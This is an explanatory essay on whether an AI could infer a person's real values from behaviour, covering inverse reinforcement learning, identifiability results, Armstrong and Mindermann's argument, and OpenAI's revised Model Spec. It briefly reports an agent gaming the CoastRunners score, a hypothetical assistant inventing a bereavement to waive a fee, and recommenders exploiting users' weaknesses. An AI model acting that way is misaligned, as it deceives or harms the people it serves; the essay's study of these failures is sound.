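# Whether an AI could infer a person's real values by observing them, and why reflection is hard to formalise

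## What are a person's real values, and why would an AI have to infer them?

Value alignment is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to make AI systems act according to what people value. Much of this work concerns large groups whose members disagree, but even a system that serves one person faces a hard problem, because people often act against what they care about. They put off things they call important, and some discover late that a goal they pursued for years meant little to them. One proposal is that an AI could infer a person's real values by observing their behaviour. Whether it could is partly a technical question for machine learning and the economics of choice, and partly a philosophical one, since the proposal assumes that "real values" refers to something definite enough to find.

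### Four answers about one doctor

Suppose a doctor in her forties goes to bed every night meaning to read, but scrolls on her phone for an hour instead and falls asleep. If anyone asks, she says she wants to read more. Some years ago she left a well-paid hospital post for a rural clinic that pays much less. What we conclude about her values depends on what we accept as evidence.

Her stated preference is what she says she wants. She says she wants to read in the evenings, and when she talks about the clinic, she says she was tired of the city. Statements are easy to collect, and they can reveal things a camera in her bedroom would not, such as what she thinks an evening is for. They can also mislead. She may say "reading" because she believes a person like her ought to read, or "the city" because it is an easy thing to tell an acquaintance.

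Her revealed preference is what her choices, taken at face value, suggest she wants. Under this idea from economics, a person who picks one option when she could have had another prefers the one she picked. She has picked up the phone on several hundred nights when the novel was within reach, so she prefers the phone. By the same rule, she prefers the clinic to the hospital. On this account her behaviour needs no explaining, because she has no unmet wish to read, only a habit of claiming one. But the rule leaves a good deal out. She chose the clinic as a package, with its patients, its salary and its distance from the city, and the choice alone does not show which part she wanted.

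Her considered values are what she holds to matter after thinking it over, which is roughly what people mean by "real values". Suppose she has a quiet week to think. She notices that half of the hour on the phone goes on messages from her sister, which she would not give up to read a novel, and half on strangers' videos, which she would gladly give up. Her choice to spend the hour on the phone did not show this difference. She also realises that reading matters less to her than she has been saying. As for the clinic, she decides that she moved in order to know the same patients for years, and that the city had little to do with it.

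Her idealised values are those she would hold if she could reflect with more information, time or ability than she really has. Philosophers have used hypothetical reflection of this kind to define what is good for a person. If the doctor could learn how every patient she would have treated at the hospital fared without her, and could live ten years of each career before choosing, she might conclude that she should have stayed, or she might be even more glad that she left. She will never go through this reflection, so nobody, including her, has seen what she would conclude.

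An AI that set out to serve her would act differently under each notion. It would order more novels if it went by her statements, and find her better videos if it went by her choices. It would keep the sister's messages and hide the rest if it followed her considered values, and it might bring up the hospital again if it followed her idealised values.

Researchers seldom specify which of these they mean. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. In the common method, people compare a model's answers and pick the better one. Developers turn many such picks into a reward function, which scores each situation or action by how much the person values it, and training then pushes the model towards high-scoring output. Smart and colleagues trace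 this practice to revealed preference theory and warn that it can reduce complicated, culturally situated values to binary choices. They drew their sample from papers that cite four well-known works on training AI with human feedback, so the finding may not apply to alignment research with other roots. But research in this tradition is influential, and a quick pick between two answers is more like the doctor's reach for her phone than her week of thinking.

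### Why instructions do not suffice

Telling an AI what to do is unreliable because an instruction specifies one thing a person wants and omits the many other things she would mind losing. In 2016, researchers trained an agent to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. This instruction left out completing the race, and the agent went round in circles collecting points without ever finishing.

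Systems that understand language well can still run into the same gap. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the latest version of OpenAI's guidelines for its models. A user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 flight-change fee waived by any means, and the airline says it makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. Taken literally, the instruction permits ChatGPT to invent a death in the family. The guidelines forbid this and require ChatGPT to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. Most users would presumably agree with that, but few would think to rule out such a lie in advance.

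People are also sometimes wrong about what they want, and understanding their words better does not help with that. Suppose the doctor tells her assistant to lock her phone at ten every night so that she will read. The assistant does exactly what she said and meant. She reads four pages a night, misses her sister's messages for a month and feels worse. Follow-up questions would have filled gaps in the instruction, but her answers would have rested on the same mistaken picture of her evenings. To do better, the assistant would have needed other evidence, such as what she does on the phone or what she had said on other occasions.

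### Optimising a life and assisting with it

How much an AI would have to know about a person depends on what she uses it for. Ambitious value learning is the attempt to infer values so well that a machine could optimise them without further correction. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes it as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour for an AI to maximise. A utility function scores outcomes. For this purpose, the essay treats it as interchangeable with a reward function if the score can depend on everything that has happened so far.

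The essay contrasts this with imitation. Much work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, aims only to reproduce what a person does, so at best it matches that person's performance. A perfect imitation of the doctor would scroll for an hour every night. Learning what she cares about is attractive because a machine could then arrange her evenings better than she does, but it would first have to work out which parts of her behaviour serve her values and which are lapses.

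Errors matter far more here than in imitation. Suppose the machine has learned to value the doctor's sleep, income and reading correctly but puts no value on her sister. If it could reorganise her week, it would give up every conversation between the two of them for a few more pages of the novel. According to the essay, even small mistakes in a specification can lead to bad results. This is also why the essay turns to data, since people are unlikely to write down a good specification just by thinking hard.

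The essay presents ambitious value learning as a solution to the "specification problem", that of defining the behaviour one would want from an AI, as distinct from computing that behaviour. It therefore assumes unlimited computing power and unlimited data, which may even include what a person would do in any simulated environment, with fake memories of her life up to that point. These assumptions remove several practical dangers, such as the machine acting on its estimate too early or the estimate failing in unfamiliar circumstances. Even with these assumptions, the essay's author is sceptical and, in the discussion beneath the essay, calls the project difficult and probably the wrong thing to aim for.

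A helpful assistant has a much more modest role. It drafts a letter to the health authority or suggests a train, and when it misjudges what a doctor wants, she corrects it and loses a minute. It needs only a rough picture of her wishes because her corrections supply the rest. But the difference is one of degree. An assistant that remembers months of conversation and is allowed to spend her money without asking each time makes more decisions that she never checks. Those decisions rely a little less on her corrections and a little more on the assistant's picture of her.

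### What developers ask of current assistants

AI companies now have to take a position on this in the rules they write for their products. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says that models must not only interpret specific instructions but also understand human intentions and values, so that they can exercise good judgement in situations the instructions do not address.

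OpenAI's revised Model Spec, quoted at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), warns against two opposite failures. A model that only follows the letter of its instructions, or that seeks immediate approval, fails in unforeseen cases. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgement for the person's and risks paternalism. OpenAI says the model should instead consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more deliberately. For example, the model can point out that someone about to send an angry email might regret it on reflection. It must not, however, treat its forecast of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made, so the forecast can justify asking her a question but not acting for her.

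OpenAI had already partly explained this restraint in *Our approach to the Model Spec*. The company argues that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would end up judging moral questions on a very broad scale. The same caution applies when the model acts on a user's behalf. In one example that Clubic relates, the model books a business trip within an agreed $4,000 budget and 24-hour limit, and it must keep to both even where exceeding them would serve the user's interests.

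Two other examples resemble the doctor's situation. In the first, a user has asked ChatGPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse and later requests a chocolate fondant. The model should ask one question, then place the order if the user confirms the exception. If the same user wants cupcakes for their child's class, it should not ask at all. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes the second example, which involves comparing job offers. The model may draw on priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes these assumptions visible and lets the person correct them.

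Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The sweets example partly supports him, because the user had announced the conflict in advance and the model only has to remember it. The doctor, however, never asked anyone to keep her off her phone. An assistant deciding whether to mention it at eleven at night would have to guess whether she would be grateful, using something like a theory of what she values. Asking before acting makes a wrong guess less harmful, but the assistant still has to guess, since it would be useless if it queried every request and would be back to following orders if it queried none.

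OpenAI concedes that these are aspirations. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports the company as saying that its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec and that it is exploring new training methods to help them internalise its principles. Anthropic, a rival developer, also works from a written document, a "constitution" for its model Claude. Mowshowitz finds that the constitution emphasises character and virtue, while OpenAI's Spec remains a set of principles and rules of action.

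### Two questions

Observing a person's behaviour may not be enough to infer her values. A woman who spends an hour on her phone every night might love her phone, or she might prefer to read but be unable to stop herself. Watching her do the same for a thousand more nights would not show which is true.

A person may not have a single set of idealised values to infer. In the discussion beneath the essay on ambitious value learning, its author suggested that someone who hears only one of two convincing moral arguments may end up with different life goals than if she had heard only the other. A reader broadly agreed, but hoped that the order of arguments alone would very rarely decide whether something very important to a person now stays important to her. If that hope is mistaken, the doctor may have several sets of idealised values, and a machine that had watched every hour of her life would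 still have to pick one.

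## What could an AI learn from watching a perfectly rational person?

Much of the difficulty in inferring people's values from their behaviour comes from their mistakes, so it helps to begin with someone who makes none. Suppose the doctor always does what best serves her values, or slips only at random. An AI that watched her could learn enough to serve her well in the circumstances it had observed, but not enough to be sure of serving her well in others.

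### How inverse reinforcement learning works

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and a machine searches by trial and error for the behaviour that earns the most reward. This suits chess, where a win can count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. But nobody can write down such numbers for how a doctor spends an evening. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, the machine therefore starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

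To infer a person's reward function from her behaviour, an AI needs a description of her world, and researchers usually use a Markov decision process. This lists the states she can be in and the actions she can take. A transition function gives the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. A discount factor, γ, sets how much less a reward counts the later it comes. At γ = 0.9, a reward tomorrow is worth nine tenths of the same reward today. In the basic version of the problem, the AI knows all of this as well as her policy, meaning what she would do in every state, and has to infer only the reward function.

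The machine then tests each possible reward function and keeps it if the person's policy would earn at least as much in total as any other policy. Ng and Russell found a shortcut, restated in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016). A reward function fits if, in every state, the person's action does at least as well as every alternative, including its later consequences. Each of these comparisons is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, so the machine can compute the whole set of reward functions that fit.

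Many different reward functions are consistent with a perfectly rational person's choices. If a doctor picks a clinic over a hospital, the AI can rule out every reward function that puts the hospital higher, but it can't tell whether the doctor values the clinic slightly more or a hundred times more. The choice is also consistent with a reward function that gives zero to everything, since someone who cares about nothing loses nothing by choosing the clinic.

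A machine could avoid the puzzle by copying her. But as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrations cover a limited range of situations, whereas a machine with a reward function can work out what to do in others. Their example is Google Maps, to their knowledge the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. Its developers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and inferred how travellers trade traffic and distance against hills, safety and scenery. This improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

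### What random slips reveal

Few people choose the same way every time. The usual remedy is to treat a person as noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational, which means that she chooses action a with probability

P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(a′))

Here U(a) is the value to her of action a, including everything it leads to, and the sum runs over all the actions she could take. β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always takes the best action. For any β above zero, she makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

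Suppose the doctor works on short placements and receives comparable offers from a rural clinic and a city hospital on ten occasions. She takes the clinic nine times. Under the rule, the odds of choosing the clinic over the hospital are exp(β × the difference in value), so odds of nine to one give β × the difference = ln 9, or about 2.2. If β is 1, the clinic is worth 2.2 more to her than the hospital, and if β is 2, it is worth 1.1 more. Her choices fit a doctor who strongly prefers the clinic but chooses carelessly just as well as one with half the preference and twice the care. Further choices would give a more exact estimate of the product, but they could not determine β and the difference in value separately.

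Ten choices also leave some doubt about the product of β and the gap, which an AI can handle with Bayes' rule. It gives each candidate a starting probability, multiplies this by the probability of her choices if the candidate were true, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose β is 1 and the AI starts out thinking that a gap of 2.2 and no gap are equally likely. Her sequence of choices has a probability of 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039, if the gap is 2.2, and 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, if there is no gap. The AI ends up 97.5% confident that the gap is 2.2. It would have much more trouble ruling out a gap of 1.4, at which she would choose the clinic 80% of the time, because her ten choices favour 2.2 over 1.4 by less than three to two.

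The AI can learn more about her preferences if she sometimes makes mistakes. If she always chose the clinic, the AI would learn that she prefers it but not by how much. Now suppose she chooses the hospital over the clinic one time in ten, but a desk job over the clinic only one time in a hundred. If the logarithm of the odds measures the strength of her preference, she prefers the clinic to the desk job about twice as strongly as she prefers it to the hospital, since ln 99 is about 4.6 and ln 9 is about 2.2. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a general version of this in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. With unlimited data, a noisily rational person's behaviour determines how she would rank every possible policy in that environment. A perfectly optimal person's behaviour determines at most which policies are best, except in a few marginal cases.

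Economists derived the same formula in a different way. In dynamic discrete choice, the branch of econometrics that Rawat and Rust compare with IRL, the person makes no mistakes. Her choices look random because she knows things that the observer does not. Perhaps the one hospital placement she accepted was close to her sister's flat. The choice probabilities are the same whether she made a mistake or had a reason the observer couldn't see, but an assistant should act differently in each case. If she made a mistake, the assistant might help her avoid the next one, and if she had a reason, it should leave her alone.

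### Differences that behaviour does not show

Some of the remaining ambiguity concerns only the units of measurement. Adding the same constant to the reward of every state, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, does not change how a perfectly rational person acts in any possible environment. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and compare it to the choice between dollars and cents. They include the all-zero reward function in this category because no experiment on a perfectly optimal person can rule it out.

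Uncertainty about β is also a minor problem. Skalse and Abate show that an AI with the wrong β only rescales the rewards it infers, so it still ranks all policies correctly. But their result assumes that β is the same for everything the person does. If the doctor is careful about jobs and careless at bedtime, an AI that assumes she is equally careful about both will misjudge how much her evenings matter to her relative to her work.

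Potential shaping is a less obvious ambiguity about when rewards arrive. Suppose a novel takes the doctor two evenings to read and γ is 0.9. She might get nothing from the first half and 10 points from the second, which makes the book worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 points on the evening she starts it. Or she might get 9 points from the first half and nothing from the second, but lose 1 point every evening she leaves the book half-read. Reading it straight through is again worth 9 points. Abandoning it halfway is worth nothing in either case, because in the second case the discounted penalties cancel the 9 points she gained. She would therefore read the same way whether she loves endings or loves beginnings and hates leaving books unfinished, so an AI could not tell which is true by watching her read.

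The general method is to give every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s) and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. In the example, Φ is 10 for the half-read book and 0 for everything else. Over any course of events, the additions cancel except for an amount that depends only on where the person started, which her choices cannot change. Because Φ can be anything, infinitely many reward functions fit her behaviour. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an explicit formula for them in a close relative of the noisily rational model. For any choice of values for each state at each time, exactly one reward function both produces those values and explains the behaviour.

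*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) emphasises that more data do not help with this. A stronger assumption can help. If rewards depend only on the state a person is in, and her world responds to her actions in a suitable way, her behaviour determines the rewards up to a constant. This result does not apply to the novel, because the reward for a half-read book depends on what she does next.

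An AI also learns nothing about rewards that the person's surroundings never test. One theorem in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows arbitrary changes to the rewards of situations that her policy never reaches. Even the situations she reaches can be uninformative. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y that lies on the way. Amin and Singh call this experimental unidentifiability, because a different maze could show which is true. In one maze, the agent walks to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x at least 11, which shows that y matters and roughly how much.

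### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and Abate show that if an AI knows a noisily rational person's β, discount factor and world, the only ambiguities left in the person's reward are potential shaping and how the reward is divided among the chance results of an action. Suppose a placement scheme tosses a coin to send the doctor to one of two clinics, and she keeps signing up. Each clinic may be worth 5 to her, or one may be worth 20 and the other −10. The average is 5 either way, so she would sign up equally often.

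An AI that only decides whether to enrol the doctor in the scheme doesn't need to know why she likes it. As long as the world keeps working in the same way and the discount factor stays the same, every reward function that fits unlimited data ranks all policies exactly as her true one does. The AI may be wrong about that, or about why she reads novels, and still make every decision correctly.

Problems can arise when the AI can do something new. If it can choose the clinic itself, it may send her to the one worth −10. Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to go right is equally likely to land directly right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. One reward function gives 1 point for each landing, while another gives −1 for landing directly right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so an agent on the slippery grid would behave the same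 under either. If the grid stops being slippery and the agent always lands where it intends, the second function penalises going right. Their theorem shows that after any change in how the world responds to actions, even a tiny change in a single state, the reward functions that fitted the old behaviour will include some that are as far apart as possible in the new environment.

A change in the discount factor has the same effect. Suppose the doctor gets 180 points from the first half of the novel, loses 190 on the second, and loses 20 for every evening she leaves it half-read. At γ = 0.9, finishing the book is worth 180 − 0.9 × 190 = 9, and she reads just as before. If an assistant decides that she is too impatient and plans her evenings with γ = 0.99, the book is worth 180 − 0.99 × 190 = −8.1 under these rewards, and the assistant would keep it from her.

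These results rule out a guarantee of success, but they do not show that a sensible system would usually fail. Nobody would believe the 180 and the −190, and an AI that favoured simple reward functions would never consider them. Skalse and Abate suggest studying how often such a system would be right, instead of whether it must be. However, a preference for simplicity is an assumption that someone adds to the data, and it does not always help. For example, it would not help an AI decide whether a doctor likes both clinics or likes one and dislikes the other, because both are equally plausible.

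Economists routinely accept this risk. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world. The researchers inferred what Danish car owners want from their choices under that tax, then simulated their choices under other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut carbon emissions. The tax on new cars had hardly varied, so these predictions depend heavily on assumptions about the form of people's preferences. An AI that proposes a life the doctor has never led would also depend heavily on such assumptions.

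### Choosing what to observe

If one environment is not enough, the AI could watch her in several. Amin and Singh ask how many it would need if it could design them freely. They assume that she is perfectly rational and that her reward depends only on the state she arrives in, which removes much of the ambiguity from the start.

The method first pairs off the states and lets the person choose, in each pair, whether to stay where she is or switch. One experiment can contain many pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. With a thousand states, about ten rounds are enough, and a similar search finds the worst. The experimenter then compares every other state with a gamble. The doctor might choose between the clinic for certain and a lottery that gives her either the best job in the world or the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds until she is indifferent,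 to find where the clinic lies between the two extremes. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the acceptable error.

Amin and Singh admit that no real experimenter has such power, so they also tested a weaker experimenter who could only build walls in a maze of 100 squares. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. From a single maze, even the best of many attempts misjudged some square by more than 5 points. When the program chose each new maze to rule out as many remaining reward functions as possible, the largest error fell to about 0.27 after 25 mazes. With randomly drawn mazes, it was still about 0.97 after 25, a level the selective program reached after 16.

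The choice of environments matters in more recent work too. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), a reward function learned from feedback in one small grid also works in a second grid, but one learned in the second can fail in the first because the feedback leaves ambiguities. Using varied environments helps because some choices arise only in certain environments.

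A person's life already provides some variety. The doctor has worked in a city and in a village, and she has had evenings with and without a phone signal. An assistant could add small experiments, such as offering the novel before she picks up the phone. But it cannot keep changing her career to see what she does, and the careers and relationships that matter most to her are the hardest to vary. An observer would also see only one path through each situation, whereas the program in the main maze experiment saw the agent's complete policy each time.

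### Values for situations she has never faced

People care about many things that they never have to make a choice about. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example that he would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, but has never had to run away from one. An AI would have to predict such values from the limited sample that people do reveal, which he calls the value generalisation problem. The problem grows with the AI's abilities, because a system that only picks the next song needs to know much less about a person than one that can bring about unprecedented events.

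An AI could infer some of a person's values statistically, much as Spotify uses a listener's history and data on other people to predict whether he will like a band he has never heard. De Font-Reaulx doubts that this would work for everything people care about. Many values depend on personal circumstances that few others share, and nobody has data on how people react to something that has never happened.

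De Font-Reaulx proposes that an AI should infer some of a person's values from their other values, since people want many things as means to something else. If Miriam wants to avoid flu and believes a vaccine would help, an AI can infer that she values being vaccinated without ever seeing her at a clinic. In his formula, the value of an outcome is its worth in itself plus the difference the person believes it makes to the expected value of other outcomes. Suppose avoiding flu is worth 10 to Miriam, and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 30% to 10%. The vaccine is then worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 to her, but it would be worth nothing if she thought she was immune. He objects that an IRL system that saw her get the injection might just conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding.

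The proposal does explain why we can be confident about strangers and scorpions. It also addresses the problem of new environments, because an AI that knows why Miriam wants the vaccine can tell that she would lose interest in one that had stopped working. But her behaviour doesn't settle what her reasons are. As long as the vaccine works, she would make the same choice if she valued the injection itself, and she might also be getting it to protect her father or satisfy her employer. De Font-Reaulx would have the AI draw on prior information about her beliefs and desires, so much of the inference would rest on that information rather than on her behaviour.

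The method can also predict only what follows from the basic values it starts with. Predictions about scorpions succeed because nearly everyone wants to stay healthy. The doctor wants to know the same patients for years, either for its own sake or because it makes her better at treating them. An AI would need to know which to predict whether she would accept a job where she kept her patients but saw them only by video. De Font-Reaulx rejects the common view that human values are irreducibly complex, but his argument shows only that people's derived values are predictable from their basic ones. The basic ones could still be numerous and unique to each person. His paper offers a formula but no experiments, so it is still unclear how well an AI could infer a person's basic and derived values from real choices.

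De Font-Reaulx himself raises a further difficulty, that some values rest on false beliefs. Someone may want cigarettes only because he thinks smoking does him almost no harm. An AI could correctly infer that he wants them and that he would not if he knew the truth, and it would still have to decide whether to buy them for him.

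## Why do a person's mistakes make their values impossible to read off behaviour alone?

Random slips can help an AI to infer a person's values, but many mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose the doctor scrolls through her phone on 285 nights out of 300, with a novel within reach. An AI that treats her as noisily rational will take the odds of nineteen to one as a measure of her preference and conclude that she values the phone more than the book. Another 300 such nights would make it more confident in that conclusion, which would be false if she is really a keen reader with little self-control at bedtime.

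To account for a person's mistakes, an AI might try to infer them along with her values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that it cannot do this from behaviour alone, however much it observes.

### Splitting behaviour into values and planning

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with two unknowns. One is her reward function, R. The other is her planner, p, which turns a reward function into a policy, π. The planner contains everything about how she gets from what she wants to what she does, including her foresight, forgetfulness and impatience. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour if

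p(R) = π

An AI that learns by observation knows π and has to work back to p and R.

The argument assumes that the AI has perfect knowledge of a person's policy and her world, so the problem is not a shortage of data and further observation would add nothing. Her policy covers even situations she will never meet, so the AI already knows what she would do if her battery died or if someone paid her to read. It also knows what she would say if a friend asked about her evenings, because talking is behaviour too.

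According to their Theorem 1, for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The proof is to choose the planner that produces π from every reward function, including R. For example, someone could claim that the doctor cares only about how a football club in Turin performs. Nothing she does could refute this, because we can always assume a planner that makes a person with that goal behave exactly as she does, treating patients all day, scrolling at bedtime and never checking the club's results.

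Conversely, the theorem implies that for any planner that could produce her behaviour, there is a reward function with which it does so. Revealed preference implicitly assumes that the planner is perfectly rational and infers the reward function on that assumption. A different planner would give a different reward function, and her behaviour is not evidence for one over the other. Smart and colleagues find that AI researchers have largely assumed that behaviour reveals values without considering alternatives.

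Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing a rational person in two sufficiently different environments can determine her rewards up to a constant. This does not help with the doctor, because an AI that knew what she would do in every environment would still have to guess her planner, the process that turns her rewards into actions.

### Four explanations of one habit

Suppose the AI knows that the doctor says at lunch that she would rather read tonight than scroll. It also knows that at bedtime she scrolls if her phone is charged and reads if the battery is flat.

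The sensible explanation is that she values reading but is present-biased, meaning she gives too little weight to later rewards. Suppose an hour of reading is worth 0.1 to her at the time and 0.7 the next morning, when she feels rested and pleased with herself, while an hour of scrolling is worth 0.5 at the time and nothing afterwards. Reading is better, by 0.8 to 0.5. But suppose she halves every later reward when she plans. At lunch, both activities are in the future, so she prefers reading, by 0.4 to 0.25. At bedtime, she halves only the morning's reward, so reading is worth 0.1 + 0.35 = 0.45 to her and she chooses scrolling, at 0.5. If her phone's battery is flat, she reads, because she still prefers that to lying in the dark.

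Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other pairs that fit any policy whatever, and they call these pairs degenerate.

| Explanation | What she values | How she chooses | What a machine maximising her reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-biased reader | Reading at 0.8 in all, scrolling at 0.5 | Halves every later reward | Help her to read |
| Indifferent planner | Nothing; every action scores 0 | Follows π regardless of reward | Anything at all |
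| Greedy planner | Doing what π prescribes, which scores 1; anything else scores 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Leave her as she is |
| Anti-greedy planner | Avoiding what π prescribes, which scores −1; anything else scores 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Stop her from doing whatever she would have done |

On the greedy account, the doctor always does what she wants. At lunch she wants to say that she would rather read, and at bedtime she wants to scroll. On the anti-greedy account, she hates doing both and always does what she hates most. All four explanations predict the same answer at lunch and the same behaviour at night. The degenerate ones will also match anything else the AI learns about her, because each is built from her complete policy.

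One rival explanation is more plausible than the degenerate ones. The doctor may prefer her phone, say otherwise at lunch because she likes to seem well read, and pick up the novel when she has nothing better to do. This also fits all three observations. The AI could offer to lock her phone and see whether she accepts, but a woman who wants to seem well read might accept that too. To learn anything from her answer, the AI must already assume something about how her choices relate to her wishes.

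### What ignorance could cost

Perhaps the AI could act cautiously without knowing which explanation is right. To see how well that might work, Armstrong and Mindermann use regret, the gap between the best achievable result and the one the AI achieves:

Reg(π, R) = V\*(R) − V(π, R)

Here π is the AI's own policy, V(π, R) is the total reward it can expect under R, and V\*(R) is the most that any policy could expect. If R might be anything, then for every π

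max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max Reg(π′, R)

where the left side takes the worst reward function for π, and the right side takes the worst combination of policy and reward function. However carefully the AI chooses, some candidate for the doctor's values makes its regret at least half as bad as the worst possible.

The proof comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), a study of agents that receive a faulty reward signal. It pairs every reward function with its opposite. Suppose an assistant decides on each of ten nights whether to lock the doctor's phone. She may get 1 point from each locked night and 0 from each unlocked night, or the reverse. If the assistant always locks the phone, its regret is 0 in one case and 10 in the other. If it locks the phone on alternate nights, its regret is 5 in both. Whatever it does, the two regrets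 add up to 10, so the larger is at least 5. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar example with two states, in which the best an agent can do is alternate between them and lose half the attainable value.

This result is a worst case over every imaginable reward function, including those that no human has. Everitt and colleagues call it unsurprising, since they allow the signal to have no connection with the truth. The theorem still shows that caution alone is not enough, and that committing to one guess can be worse than hedging.

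A milder and more familiar danger is that the AI caters to the doctor's weaknesses because they predict what she does. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a system that recommends one video a day to each of 150 users. Some features of a video matched a user's preferences, while others, such as cliff-hangers, exploited her irrationalities. When the system was given both and chose videos to be watched to the end, users finished about 77% of them but were left about 2.4 points a day worse off than if they had done something else. When it chose what users would prefer, they finished only about 46% but were left about 3 points better off. Gorman and Armstrong built the division between preferences and irrationalities into their model, whereas an AI that only watched the doctor would have to work it out.

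### Why simple explanations do not help

Scientists constantly face data that fit infinitely many theories, and they usually prefer the simplest. If several points lie along a straight line, a complicated curve could also pass through all of them, but the line tends to predict the next point better. One might expect this rule, known as Occam's razor, to rule out the football explanation and similar ones.

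Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing. Suppose the shortest program for the doctor's policy is a million bits long. Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair produces that policy, and the instruction to do this takes, say, 100 bits. No compatible pair can therefore be shorter than 999,900 bits, because adding the instruction to it would give a program for the policy shorter than a million bits.

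The degenerate pairs come very close to this minimum. To describe the indifferent planner, we write out the policy and add "do this whatever the reward", with a reward function of zero. For the greedy planner, we add "score 1 for what the policy prescribes" and "take the highest score". If each addition takes about 100 bits, these pairs are only a few hundred bits longer than the shortest possible pair. A sensible explanation that needed another 50,000 bits to describe the doctor's biases would rank far below them on simplicity.

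Simplicity also fails to separate the sensible explanation from its mirror image. Define −p as the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with the opposite one. Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

In the doctor's case, (−p, −R) means that reading is worth −0.8 to her and scrolling −0.5, and that she plans as if she wanted the reverse. A machine acting on this description would keep her from reading, though the description differs from (p, R) only by two minus signs. The minus signs add a few bits to the description's length, but which pair needs them depends on whether the programming language treats maximising or minimising as basic.

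One weakness of the argument is that it depends on the choice of language. One could invent a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by calling a language reasonable only if it can turn any compatible pair into a degenerate or reversed one with little added length. That comes close to assuming the result. Ordinary programming languages do meet the condition, though, since finding the highest score in a list takes only a few lines. A language designed to make the sensible pair short would already contain a theory of what people want and where they go wrong.

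Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help. One might penalise slow programs, which would count against the greedy pair because it consults the whole policy once for every action it considers. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that a programmer can remove most of this delay, and that the indifferent pair is no slower than the policy itself. One might instead require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, but a degenerate explanation can meet that requirement by mixing the two methods, for example by treating the doctor as indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends.

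However, in a note to an essay in which Armstrong presents an earlier version of the argument, the editor warns that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. It does not clearly extend to regularisation, the techniques machine learning uses to favour simple models, though the editor thinks these would probably fail too.

### Is the sensible explanation really complex?

The case against Occam's razor also requires the sensible pair to be noticeably longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this but cannot prove it, because a proof would need an exact definition of "sensible", which would probably solve the original problem.

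The first argument is that human biases are very detailed. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include the strength of each such effect in every situation. For the doctor, it would have to include how her impatience varies with the length of her shift, and whether that impatience also explains why she answers her sister's messages.

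A further argument is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake, so any particular account of mistakes reflects choices that the behaviour does not dictate. One study found that Americans and Indians explain the same actions in systematically different ways. Another asked people about the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and found that they disagreed about which choice was rational and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour and have not found one.

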